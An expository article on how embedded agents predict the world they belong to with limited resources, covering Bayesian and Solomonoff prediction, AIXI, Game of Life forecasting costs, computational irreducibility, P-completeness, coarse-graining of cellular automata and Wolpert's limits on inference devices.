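# How agents inside the world predict it with limited resources: the tradeoffs among speed, precision, accuracy and scope

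## What does it mean for an agent to predict a world that contains it?

An embedded agent is a physical part of the environment it predicts and acts on. An agent here is anything that chooses its actions based on what it expects to happen, such as a person, a crow or a delivery robot. Each predicts with a brain or computer that is part of the same world as the events it predicts, stores far less detail than that world contains, and needs energy and time to run, during which events continue. Such an agent can't make forecasts that are at once immediate, detailed, reliable and about everything, so it has to trade speed, precision, accuracy and scope against one another. The subject belongs to agent foundations, a field on the border of computer science, decision theory and philosophy that studies what agents are and how they ought to reason.

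Much of the standard theory describes what theorists call a dualistic agent, which stands outside its environment and exchanges only fixed inputs and outputs with it. Dualistic agents are easier to understand than embedded ones, and theorists use them as the ideal against which to measure embedded agents.

### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses two characters to illustrate the contrast. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and is uncertain only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the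 game.

Emmy and her actions are part of the real world she is trying to understand. She has no screen or controller separating her from it. Demski and Garrabrant list four characteristics of agents like her. These agents have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of parts similar to the environment. Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating these characteristics as separate, since Emmy can improve herself only because she is made of parts.

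For prediction, what matters most is that Emmy is smaller than her world and made of the same stuff. The missing channels are mainly a problem for decision theory, and self-improvement raises separate questions about trusting one's successors. A memory of n bits can be in 2ⁿ different states. A world that contains this memory and anything else has more states than that, so the memory can't have a different state for each state of the world. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, the illustrated web version of the same material, says, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." A fully detailed model of the environment would include a fully detailed model of the agent, which would have to be as big as the whole agent. The argument assumes a finite memory, since an infinite fractal does contain perfect copies of itself, but that seems a safe assumption for any machine or living thing.

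Emmy's thinking is a physical process, like rain or traffic, because Emmy is made of the same parts as the rest of the world. It takes time and energy, and other things can interrupt it.

### The outsider's ideal

Alexei's way of learning has a precise form, Bayesian updating. He starts with a set of hypotheses and a prior probability for each. When evidence e arrives, he multiplies the probability of each hypothesis h by how strongly h predicted e, and rescales so that the total is 1:

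$$P(h\mid e)=\frac{P(e\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

Suppose a coin is either fair or comes up heads 90% of the time, and both seem equally likely beforehand. Three heads in a row have probability 0.125 if the coin is fair and 0.729 if it is biased. After three heads, the probability that the coin is biased is therefore 0.729/0.854, or about 85%, and the probability of a fourth head is about 84%.

Forecasts made this way can be scored by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what then happened. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) shows that the total log loss of a Bayesian mixture exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by at most −log w, where w is the hypothesis's prior weight. This is because the mixture gives every sequence at least w times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. In the coin example, w is one half, so not knowing which coin is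 being tossed adds at most one bit to the total loss, however many tosses there are.

That bound holds even if every hypothesis is false. Most of the other things people want from Bayesian reasoning need realizability, the assumption that the true world is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads one time in three or two times in three. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis and each tail halves them, so the odds depend only on the lead of heads over tails. With a lead of ten heads, the agent is 99.9% sure the coin is biased towards heads. Because the lead never settles, the agent will later be just as sure the coin is biased towards tails, and it will keep swinging between the two forever. Demski and Garrabrant add that, without realizability, an agent can also have badly calibrated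 probabilities, make bad estimates of averages and hidden variables, and infer the wrong causal structure. If hypotheses are complete descriptions of the world, the true one is never among those Emmy considers, and much of the later theory tries to do without realizability.

Bayesian updating also assumes logical omniscience, which means knowing all the consequences of one's beliefs. To multiply by P(e | h), the agent has to know what h predicts, and working that out may take more computation than the agent can do. A small agent might store the right theory, since the laws of physics and the initial conditions could turn out to have a short description, but it could work out their consequences only very roughly. It would then have logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts it already has.

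How large could the set of hypotheses be? In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed using every program. Take a universal machine U, a computer that can run any program, and feed it coin flips as its program. The probability that its output begins with the string x is

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x}2^{-|p|}$$

where |p| is the length of program p in bits and 2^(−|p|) is the chance that the coin flips spell it out. A 10-bit program that reproduces the data adds about a thousandth to the sum, a 20-bit one about a millionth, so short explanations dominate. To forecast the next bit, divide M of the longer string by M of the string so far. According to Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, if some computable process generates the data, this predictor makes at most E + O(√E) errors, where E is the number made by someone who knew the process from the start. If the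 informed predictor errs ten thousand times, Solomonoff's errs more often by some constant times a hundred.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, turns the predictor into an agent. At each step it takes all the programs that fit its history of actions and percepts and weights them by length in the same way. It uses them to predict the results of each possible course of action to the end of its lifetime, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI is by definition the upper bound of universal intelligence, measured as expected reward over all computable environments, with simple ones weighted more heavily.

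AIXI is also uncomputable, and so is the predictor inside it. An argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam in 1963, and that Sterkenburg restates, shows that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern, as AIXI's predictor does. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by repeatedly choosing a next bit to which it gives probability one half or less. The sequence is computable because this procedure computes it, but the predictor never learns it. Leike and Hutter prove a stronger result for AIXI in its standard form, which is that no program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's choice. Such a program does exist for a version that accepts slightly less than the best reward.

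Opinions differ on how much this matters. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) reports that Solomonoff thought his predictor could still serve as a gold standard. Sterkenburg is more sceptical, because a forecaster can't wait forever for better approximations and must at some point use the current one. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the approximation and the rule together form an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

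Demski and Garrabrant accept an ideal that nobody can run, but they object that AIXI explains rationality only by making the agent much bigger than the environment it has to learn about. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, make a related point that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment among its hypotheses. If AIXI is placed inside a world, its history of actions and percepts therefore comes from a process it has not considered, and realizability fails even though AIXI considers every computable environment. This seems the more serious objection, because extra computing alone doesn't fix the problem. Wyeth and Hutter describe a variant, reflective AIXI, that restores realizability by also considering machines able to consult a special oracle (an imagined device that answers questions ordinary programs can't). This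 variant still needs unlimited computing, which no embedded agent has.

### Speed, precision, accuracy and scope

An embedded agent trades off speed, precision, accuracy and scope, which need compatible definitions. Most of the notation here comes from the physicist David Wolpert's model of physical computers. In *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part I* (2000), a computer starts at time 0 with an input that specifies a question q about the state of the world at a later time T. A grid of finite resolution over the quantity of interest defines the set of possible answers, A(q). The computer must give its answer at a time τ, before T. Q is the set of questions the computer can handle.

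Wolpert proved that no computer inside the universe can be guaranteed to answer correctly every question that can be put to it. If we replace that guarantee with a probability of being right, the set-up gives measures of speed, precision, accuracy and scope.

| Quantity | Meaning | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | How soon the answer comes, compared with the time left before the event | the lead, T − τ |
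| Precision | How finely the forecast divides the possible outcomes | log₂ of the number of answers in A(q), in bits |
| Accuracy | How often the forecast agrees with what happens | the probability that the answer given is the true one |
| Scope | Which variables, over what region, how far ahead | the set Q |

The time horizon T is part of scope. When a forecast gives probabilities, a score such as log loss takes the place of the third row.

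A pedestrian at the kerb sees a car coming at 50 km/h and needs five seconds to walk across the street. At time 0, the pedestrian has to predict whether the car will still be short of the crossing at T = 6 seconds, when it will have travelled about 83 metres. An answer after one second leaves a lead of five seconds, just enough for the walk. An answer after three seconds comes too late to use, even if it is correct. The precision needed is one bit, because a yes-or-no answer is a grid of two cells. Predicting the car's position to the nearest metre on a 128-metre stretch would take 128 cells, or seven bits, which the pedestrian doesn't need. Scope includes whether the same person can also judge bicycles, wet roads and lorries that are about to turn, and whether the judgement reaches six seconds ahead or thirty. Accuracy is the share of such judgements that are correct. Someone who crosses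 four times a day and is right 99.9% of the time is wrong about once every eight months, so crossing safely requires very high accuracy but very little precision. A tennis player receiving a serve needs a rather different balance of speed, precision, accuracy and scope.

We need three terms from information theory to measure the value of a forecast. A bit is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers, such as how a fair coin landed. Entropy is the average number of bits gained by learning an outcome. It is 1 bit for a fair coin but only 0.47 bits for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, because that coin is easier to predict. Mutual information is the average number of bits by which learning one thing reduces the entropy of another. If a friend reports a fair coin's result correctly 90% of the time, hearing the report reduces the coin's entropy from 1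 bit to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information between the report and the coin is 0.53 bits.

A prediction can therefore be more precise without being more informative. A weather forecast might give tomorrow's temperature to a hundredth of a degree, but most of those digits may carry no information about the actual temperature.

### What being inside the world adds

A resource-bounded agent has limited computing time, memory, energy and observations. The person at the kerb has a second or so, a rough memory of how fast cars go, whatever energy the brain can spare, and perhaps two glances. The number of observations needed can grow quickly as an agent predicts further ahead. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells, each cell's next state depends on itself and its eight neighbours. To predict one cell a single step ahead, an observer needs to see a block of 9 cells. Two steps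 ahead takes 25 cells, and ten steps takes 441.

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) use the Game of Life as an example of a world that could run an agent as a pattern within itself. Researchers who study learning under limits usually impose the limits by hand, capping the agent's storage or compute. This model needs no such cap, because the agent occupies finitely many cells and those cells bound its capacity. Whatever its size, there are therefore patterns of behaviour that it can't produce.

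Limited resources alone don't make an agent embedded, though. A chess program on an old laptop has little memory and runs slowly, but if it plays without a clock, the position doesn't change while it computes. Its memory isn't made of chess pieces, and it isn't a piece on the board. Emmy's world changes while she thinks, and she and her memory are part of it.

An agent's world keeps changing while the agent thinks. In the standard mathematical model of sequential choice, the Markov decision process, the agent observes a state and picks an action, and the state then changes. Ramstedt and Pal (2019) point out in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* that people often use this model as though the environment stood still while the agent chose. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) changes a single rule so that the environment advances one frame at fixed intervals, applying whatever action the agent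 has submitted by then, or a default (typically doing nothing) if there is none. The goals and physics stay the same, but the agent can no longer be just a mapping from states to actions. It has to be a procedure that runs in time and decides how many frames to spend thinking.

*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) observes that language models are usually trained to reason as if their environment stands still while they think, which works well for writing code. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in environments that keep changing, using the games *Freeway*, *Snake* and *Overcooked*. As difficulty and time pressure rose, a system that combined quick reactions with slower planning did better than systems that relied on either alone. Three games are a narrow base, but the result is consistent with the pedestrian example.

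Thinking also uses resources that acting needs. Taking one second to judge the car leaves only five of the six seconds for crossing, and the pedestrian can't watch the kerb while watching the car. Alexei, by contrast, can think all night without weakening his character in the game. In Lewandowski and colleagues' model, agents use the same finite capacity to behave in complex ways and to keep that behaviour predictable from past experience, so using more of it for one leaves less for the other.

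Emmy also has to predict herself. The driver may brake on seeing her step off the kerb, so the car's position at T depends on what she does, which depends on where she expects the car to be. AIXI's hypotheses treat the agent's actions as inputs from outside. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the agent hypotheses about whole universes that include its own behaviour, so it predicts its actions as well as its perceptions. More memory and time improve such forecasts in many cases, but not all. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the final route of a road still under construction, while the building crew reads the map and builds the road to prove it wrong. No map the crew reads will be accurate, however long the mapmaker works on it.

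## Why do speed, precision, accuracy and scope compete?

Speed, precision, accuracy and scope compete because all four use the same limited supply of computation. Conway's Game of Life is simple enough to count that computation exactly. Each cell is either live or dead, and all the cells update at the same time at every tick. A live cell with two or three live neighbours out of eight stays live, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live, and every other cell is dead at the next tick.

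### Counting the cost of a forecast

Suppose a forecaster outside the grid can see every cell and wants the exact state of a block of n by n cells k ticks from now. That block depends on a block of n+2 by n+2 cells one tick earlier, which depends on a block of n+4 by n+4 cells the tick before. The forecaster therefore has to compute n² cells for the last tick, (n+2)² for the tick before it, and so on back to the first. The total number of cell updates is

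$$C(n,k)=\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}(n+2i)^2$$

Forecasting one cell ten ticks ahead takes 1,330 updates and twenty ticks ahead takes 10,660, so doubling the horizon multiplies the work by about eight.

Suppose the forecaster's computer makes 1,000 updates per tick and has to finish by the time the event happens. A forecast k ticks ahead can use at most 1,000k updates, which limits how far ahead the forecaster can predict for each block size.

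| Block | Longest horizon | Updates needed | Updates available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 by 1 | 27 ticks | 26,235 | 27,000 |
| 11 by 11 | 19 ticks | 18,259 | 19,000 |
| 21 by 21 | 10 ticks | 9,330 | 10,000 |
| 31 by 31 | 1 tick | 961 | 1,000 |

A 32 by 32 block has 1,024 cells, too many for the forecaster to predict even one tick ahead. Making the computer a hundred times faster extends the horizon for a single cell only about tenfold, from 27 ticks to 273.

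These horizons leave almost no time to act on the answer. The 27-tick forecast takes 26.2 ticks to compute, so its lead is less than one tick. The longest lead is about 10.5 ticks, from forecasting 16 ticks ahead, which takes about 5.5 ticks to compute. Exact simulation on this computer therefore can't give eleven ticks' warning about a cell.

The forecaster can gain time by ignoring distant cells, but the forecast may then be wrong. An exact forecast of one cell 27 ticks ahead starts from a block of 55 by 55 cells. If the forecaster instead simulates only the 15 by 15 block around the cell and treats everything outside it as dead, each simulated tick takes at most 225 updates. The forecast is then ready in about six ticks instead of 26, which leaves a lead of almost 21. This simulation runs more than four times as fast as the world, so it can go as far ahead as the forecaster likes. Influence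 spreads by at most one cell per tick, so the ignored cells can't affect the centre before the eighth tick, and the forecast is certainly right up to the seventh. After that, it stays right until something outside the block affects the centre, which may take thousands of ticks in a quiet part of the grid and hardly any in a busy one.

Another way to save time is to ask a coarser question. The exact state of a 21 by 21 block takes 441 bits to write down. The number of live cells in it takes fewer than nine bits, and whether more than a tenth of them are live takes only one. The forecaster can estimate the density of live cells without simulating any of them. If each cell is live with probability p, independently of the others, then counting the ways to have two or three live neighbours gives the expected density one tick later:

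$$p'=28\,p^3(1-p)^5(3-p)$$

A random grid that is half live will therefore be about 27% live at the next tick, and the calculation takes the same time for a block of any size. It becomes less accurate further ahead, because it assumes that cells are independent, and cells that share neighbours don't stay independent. Applied repeatedly, the formula settles at about 37% live, whereas real random grids thin out to a few per cent. Someone who had watched many grids run down would predict the long-run figure better by remembering the average than by using the formula.

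### A predictor made of cells

So far the forecaster, like Alexei, has looked at the whole grid from outside and computed on a machine that isn't in it. An embedded predictor would be a pattern of live and dead cells, following the same rules at the same speed as everything around it. Lewandowski and colleagues note that Life can simulate a universal computer, so such a pattern could run any program, but it would run slowly. The OTCA metapixel, which Brice Due completed in 2006, is a large Life pattern that behaves like a single Life cell. It reportedly covers 2,048 by 2,048 cells and takes 35,328 ticks to compute one tick of the cell it imitates. A predictor built from metapixels would fall further behind the world with every step it computed.

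A circuit designed for speed could surely do better, but it would still have to wait for its data. A cell's state k ticks from now can depend on any cell up to k cells away in each direction. Nothing in Life travels faster than one cell per tick, so information about the farthest of these cells takes k ticks to reach the cell being predicted. Every other place in the grid is farther from some of them. So wherever the predictor sits, it can't gather everything the forecast might depend on before the event happens. Alexei doesn't have this problem because he sees all the cells at once.

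An embedded predictor therefore has to use regularities, which let it skip steps and make good guesses about cells it hasn't observed. A glider, for example, is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. The predictor can divide a million ticks by four to find that the glider will have moved 250,000 cells along its diagonal by then. Simulating even one cell exactly that far ahead would take more than 10¹⁸ updates. But the division gives the right answer only if nothing hits the glider on the way, and making sure of that would mean examining all the cells the shortcut let the predictor ignore.

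A predictor can also use memory to gain speed. A block of 4 by 4 cells determines its central 2 by 2 cells one tick later. There are only 65,536 such blocks, so a forecaster can work them all out once and then look up four cells at a time. A block of 8 by 8 determines its central 4 by 4 cells two ticks later, but there are about 18 billion billion of those, too many for any table. HashLife, an algorithm that Bill Gosper published in 1984, stores results only for blocks that have come up, and combines them into results for larger blocks, which reach further ahead. It can jump billions of ticks at once in a very regular pattern, where the same blocks keep recurring, but it saves little time in a disordered one, where new blocks keep appearing and fill up the memory.

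### Computational irreducibility

In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram suggested that many processes have no such shortcuts. He called a process computationally irreducible if there is no quicker way to find its state after a million steps than to run all million. He thought that such processes were common in nature and that this was why physicists found complex systems so hard to model.

Most of his examples were elementary cellular automata, which are simpler than Life. An elementary automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of states, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2⁸, or 256, rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. In Rule 110, a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1 (Cook 2009, *A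 Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*). Cook had earlier proved that this rule can imitate any computer. Simulating one cell of an elementary automaton t steps ahead takes t² updates, or a trillion for a million steps.

Wolfram guessed from numerical experiments that most of the rules with complex behaviour were irreducible, but a rule can look complex and still have a shortcut. In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. From a random start, the rule produces rows that look like noise. Yet the state of a cell 1,024 steps from now is 1 if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right is 1 now. A million steps ahead, the answer depends only on whether the number of 1s among 128 particular cells is odd or even, so a forecaster can check those cells instead of making a trillion updates.

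Wolfram's definition of irreducibility is also imprecise. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006), in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, point out that it isn't always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of computer. Wolfram also accepted that irreducible systems might have some "superficial reducibility", but didn't clearly distinguish this from true reducibility. Israeli and Goldenfeld use undecidability instead. A process is undecidable if no algorithm can reliably answer some question about its long-run behaviour, such as whether a pattern will ever die out. Mathematicians can prove undecidability, and have done so for Life and Rule 110. But undecidability concerns behaviour over unlimited time, whereas an agent with a deadline wants to know what will happen by tick 1,000. A computer can always work that out eventually,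 so the agent's problem is how long the computation takes.

According to the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, for any reasonable time limit there are problems that a program can solve within the limit but that no program can solve in substantially less time. The proof resembles Putnam's argument against a universal predictor. It uses a program D that reads the text of any program, runs that program on its own text until the time limit, and then gives the opposite answer. If a much faster program F always gave the same answers as D, then D would have time to finish running F on F's text and would give the opposite answer, so no such F can exist.

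Because Life can run any program, the theorem applies to it too. The work of forecasting a lone glider grows only with the number of digits in the horizon, so looking a billion ticks ahead takes little more work than looking a thousand ahead. No method can do this for every pattern in Life, since it would then predict the output of every program just as quickly, which the theorem rules out. This limit doesn't depend on any unproven assumption. It still allows smaller speedups, and it doesn't apply to one pattern at one horizon, because a program could store that answer in advance.

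### Would more processors help?

A forecaster with many processors could update many cells at once. According to *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* (Moore and Nordahl, 1997), predicting one site of a d-dimensional automaton t steps ahead by simulation takes on the order of t^(d+1) steps on one processor, but only about t with a processor for each cell. The automaton's own grid works like a parallel computer with one processor per cell, which is partly why a smaller machine can't easily outpace it. To get far ahead, the forecaster needs a method whose parallel time grows much more slowly than t, for example as a power of log t (log₂ t is about 20 when t is a million).

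P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NC is the class of problems that a parallel computer with a polynomial number of processors can solve much faster, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm of the problem's size. A problem in P is P-complete if a fast parallel solution to it would give one for every other problem in P. If any P-complete problem were in NC, the two classes would therefore be the same. Moore and Nordahl write that this would be almost as surprising as P = NP, which would mean that finding a solution is never much harder than checking one.

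Their own proof is about lattice gases, in which particles move around a grid and collide by fixed rules. They use streams of particles as wires and collisions as logic gates, so that whether a particle appears at a given place and time depends on the output of a logic circuit. A fast way to predict the gas would therefore be a fast way to evaluate any circuit, and it is hard to imagine doing that without working through the circuit layer by layer. Griffeath and Moore, in *Life Without Death is P-complete*, prove the same for a variant of Life in which live cells never die.

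The proof for Rule 110 took longer because Cook's original way of running a computer inside the rule seemed to need exponential time, which is too slow for a P-completeness proof. *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (Neary and Woods, 2006) showed that polynomial time is enough. Predicting t steps of Rule 110, whose table has only eight entries, is therefore P-complete, which means it is as hard to do in parallel as any problem in P.

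This doesn't prove that there are no shortcuts. It assumes that NC and P differ, which nobody has proved. Even if they differ, some parallel method might predict t steps in time √t, turning a million steps into a thousand. Moore and Nordahl show that their lattice gases can't be predicted in parallel time t^α with α below one half, unless every problem in P can also be sped up by some power. They conjecture that α is 1, which would mean that no method would be faster than simulating every step. Moriarty, Machta and Greenlaw had earlier proposed α as a measure of how much a system's behaviour depends on its history. For an agent short of time, α seems a better definition of irreducibility than undecidability, because it measures how much time parallel computing can save.

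Neither P-completeness nor the ability to run any program implies that predicting a system requires simulating every step in order. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues otherwise, claiming that because Rule 110 can run any program, finding a cell's state at row N means simulating every step in order, "without shortcuts". Wolfram, more cautiously, writes on Wolfram Science that he strongly suspects irreducibility keeps Rules 30 and 110 out of NC, but that there's no known way to establish it for certain.

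### Coarse questions about irreducible processes

Irreducibility concerns exact forecasts, which people seldom need. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether an automaton that is hard to predict exactly might be easy to predict roughly. They tried to coarse-grain each of the 256 elementary rules, which means replacing its detailed description with a shorter one that merges many states into one. To do this they grouped the cells into blocks of N and looked for a way P of labelling the blocks, together with a new rule g that works on the labels alone:

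$$P\big(f^{N}(x_1,x_2,x_3)\big)=g\big(P(x_1),P(x_2),P(x_3)\big)$$

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are neighbouring blocks, and f^N gives the middle block after N steps of the original rule. If the equation holds for all possible blocks, a forecaster can label the blocks in the starting row, discard their details and run g on the labels. This requires N times fewer cells and N times fewer steps. The forecast is less precise but no less accurate, because the labels are never wrong.

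Rule 146 shows how much easier prediction can be with less detail. A cell becomes 1 if its neighbourhood is 001, 100 or 111, and the result looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped cells into blocks of three and labelled a block 1 only if all three cells were 1. The labels then follow Rule 128, in which a cell stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. A run of 1s therefore loses one label from each end per step, so a run of 100 disappears after 50 steps, or 150 steps of the original rule. A change to one block can spread through the detailed pattern without limit, but if the block's label stays the same, the change never affects any later label.

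Rule 184 is a crude model of traffic on a one-lane road, in which a 1 is a car that moves right whenever the next space is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld labelled each pair of cells as empty, half full or full, and found a three-label automaton that shows where the jams and empty stretches are but doesn't track individual cars.

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules in this way. The 16 exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the versions of each made by swapping left with right, 0 with 1, or both. They suspected that they had failed on these only for lack of computing power. The number of ways to label blocks of N cells with two labels is 2^(2^N), which is 65,536 for blocks of four but about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) searched all two-label coarse-grainings up to blocks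 of seven on a laptop, by abandoning a labelling as soon as part of it broke the equation. They found 56 new coarse-grainings between elementary rules, all with blocks of five or six, but none for the 16 rules. It is still unknown whether those 16 can be coarse-grained at all. This matters for an agent with limited resources because a coarse model that takes little computation to run can take a great deal to find.

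A success rate of 240 out of 256 is surprisingly high. With blocks of two, about a third of the elementary rules have a two-label coarse-graining, compared with roughly one in 16 million randomly chosen four-state automata. Israeli and Goldenfeld suggest that the elementary rules do better because a simple rule run for N steps still has a short description, however large its table, and so has plenty of structure to exploit. They conjecture that almost every automaton can be coarse-grained at a large enough scale. Their experiments support this, but they couldn't prove it.

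Coarse-graining can make some irreducible rules predictable. Rule 110 is an example, though Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call it trivial. The rule can never produce the sequence 01010, so if that block is labelled 1 and every other block of five is labelled 0, all the labels are 0 from the first coarse step onwards. Israeli and Goldenfeld's 2006 paper has a better example, a 14-state automaton by Albert and Culik that can imitate every other automaton. Some entries in its table don't matter for that purpose, and they filled those in so that the cell keeps its state. With blocks of two, the automaton then has a coarse version whose four labels never change. This version records three kinds of lasting structure and ignores everything else. Rule 146 has a more interesting coarse version than either, but nobody has proved that Rule 146 is irreducible.

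Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of physical complexity. The elementary rules are rather weak evidence for this, since the proven examples among them are dull. Moore and Nordahl mention a stronger example, an automaton made of colliding billiard balls that can carry out any computation. Following its individual balls is as hard as running any program, yet its large-scale averages obey the heat equation, which is linear and easy to solve. Similarly, we can predict how warm the middle of a metal bar will be in an hour without following its atoms.

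Even exact forecasts of Rule 110 can be made with somewhat less computation. After N steps, many blocks of N cells can no longer occur, so a predictor can leave them out of its table. With blocks of 21 cells, the shortened table is about 3% of the full size, according to Israeli and Goldenfeld. At each block size, this reduces the work by a constant factor. That helps an agent that has to decide by a deadline, but looking twice as far ahead still multiplies the work by the same factor as before.

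### Can a map outpace its territory?

The difference between exact and coarse forecasts was also central to a dispute under the forum post *The territory is isomorphic to an equivalence class of its maps*. Commenters disagreed about whether a model of the world (a "map") that is part of the world (the "territory") can predict what the world will do before it happens.

According to one post, an agent inside the universe can't predict the universe's full history, even with the laws of physics and the initial conditions written down, because its computation would itself be part of that history.

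A commenter objected that a map only has to provide answers to the questions people ask, so it doesn't need to have everything written out in advance. The commenter added that one program can predict another whether or not either is running, and that people can build computers in which a small part predicts what the rest will do. The author replied that such predictions outpace the territory locally, by throwing away information nobody cares about, such as distant solar flares.

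They still disagreed about how large an area "locally" could cover. The author thought there must be some limit for real agents, since humans can't predict everything in the galaxy. The commenter thought there was no limit, and imagined a galaxy-sized computer in which nothing is happening. A human inside it could predict that nothing will happen for eons, be paused for eons, and turn out to be right.

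No memory inside the world could hold the world's full history. An agent can avoid storing it by answering one question at a time, but the time hierarchy theorem still limits how quickly it can answer, because some questions will be about the results of long computations. A region's size doesn't determine how hard it is to predict. A galaxy where nothing happens is easier to predict than a small, turbulent block of cells in Conway's Game of Life.

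Irreducibility also sets a minimum number of steps for a forecast, not a minimum number of seconds. Suppose a laptop runs a Life grid at ten ticks per second. A second program on the same laptop can run a copy of the grid at a thousand ticks per second and soon be hours ahead, even if there is no shortcut for predicting the pattern. This works because the first program uses only a small part of the laptop's computing power. A predictor inside the universe can't get ahead of the whole universe this way, because it has no faster machine to run on.

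## Is there anything an agent inside the universe can never predict?

Most of the limits described so far come from the time that forecasts take, so an infinitely fast computer would free an embedded agent from them. But the agent would still have finite storage, and its predictions would still be part of the world it was predicting. Physicists and philosophers have used these two facts to argue that some things are unpredictable for any agent inside the universe.

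### What fits inside an agent

The size argument, by which Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an agent can't hold a complete model of its world, seems to have counterexamples. A quine is a program that prints its own code. It doesn't store a copy of itself that contains another copy, and so on. It stores one piece of text and uses it twice, as this English version does:

*Print this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

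Following the instruction reproduces the whole line, so a finite agent can produce a complete description of its own program. A finite object can even contain a complete and true description of its current contents, as a notebook does if the only writing in it is "This sentence is the only thing written in this notebook."

The world may also be easier to describe than its size suggests. One line is enough to describe an infinite Game of Life grid that is empty except for one glider. A part can even take longer to describe than the whole. A short program can print every thousand-digit number, but most of those numbers have no description much shorter than a thousand digits. Similarly, a complete description of a universe might be shorter than a complete description of one person in it.

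None of this helps an agent that has to record which of many possible states the world is in. The notebook can describe itself only because it is almost blank. If its pages could hold any text, most ways of filling them would have no description short enough to fit on the first page. Similarly, someone with a program that prints every thousand-digit number still needs about a thousand digits to specify one of them.

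Suppose an agent's memory has n bits, and the rest of the world has m bits that can each be 0 or 1 whatever the memory contains. The agent can keep a complete record of the rest of the world only if m is no larger than n. If m is ten bits larger, each state of the memory must represent 1,024 states of the world on average. If the laws of physics tied most of the world's bits together, the agent would need to record only the ones that could vary independently. The size argument therefore holds for a finite agent in a world with more independent detail than its memory can store, which seems to describe our world. In a related result about measurement, Thomas Breuer proved in 1995 that no observer can distinguish all the possible states of a system that contains the observer.

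These results limit how much an agent can know at once. They don't identify any particular question that the agent can't answer, since the answer to a yes-or-no question takes up only one bit.

### Wolpert's inference devices

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and every position in nature at one moment, and could calculate the whole future from them. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, argues that no such intellect could exist inside the universe it predicts, even if that universe were deterministic.

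Let U be the set of all histories of the universe, over all time, that the laws of physics allow. A predictor inside the universe behaves differently in different histories, so Wolpert describes it with two functions of the history u. The setup function X(u) gives the question someone puts to the predictor, along with its program and data. The conclusion function Y(u) gives its answer, which is +1 for yes and −1 for no. Wolpert calls the pair (X, Y) an inference device.

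Let Γ(u) be whatever the device is trying to predict, such as the state of the sky at noon. The device weakly infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup x such that

$$\text{in every history with } X(u)=x,\quad Y(u)=+1 \ \text{ exactly when } \ \Gamma(u)=\gamma$$

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives the example of a device that predicts at 11 a.m. whether the sky will be cloudy at noon. It needs one setup for the question "will it be cloudy?" and another for "will it be clear?". A setup doesn't qualify if it leads to a wrong answer in even one possible history.

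The definition is very lenient in other ways. The device can give its answer after the event, and a correct answer counts even if it is accidental. Wolpert's smallest example has only three possible histories.

| History | Setup X | Answer Y | Quantity Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | 1 |
| b | 2 | no | 1 |
| c | 1 | no | 2 |

With setup 1, the device correctly answers "is Γ equal to 1?", giving yes in history a and no in history c. Setup 2 occurs only in history b, where the device correctly answers no to "is Γ equal to 2?". The device therefore weakly infers Γ, although with setup 2 it could be answering no without any information about Γ. Because the definition requires so little, it is more striking when a device can't meet it.

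Every device fails to infer at least one thing, which is its own answer. To infer Y, it would need a setup for "is your answer yes?" and another for "is your answer no?". With the setup for "is your answer no?", the device would have to say yes exactly when it says no, so that

$$Y(u)=-Y(u)$$

Neither +1 nor −1 equals its own negative, so no setup works. Wolpert calls this result the first Laplace's demon theorem.

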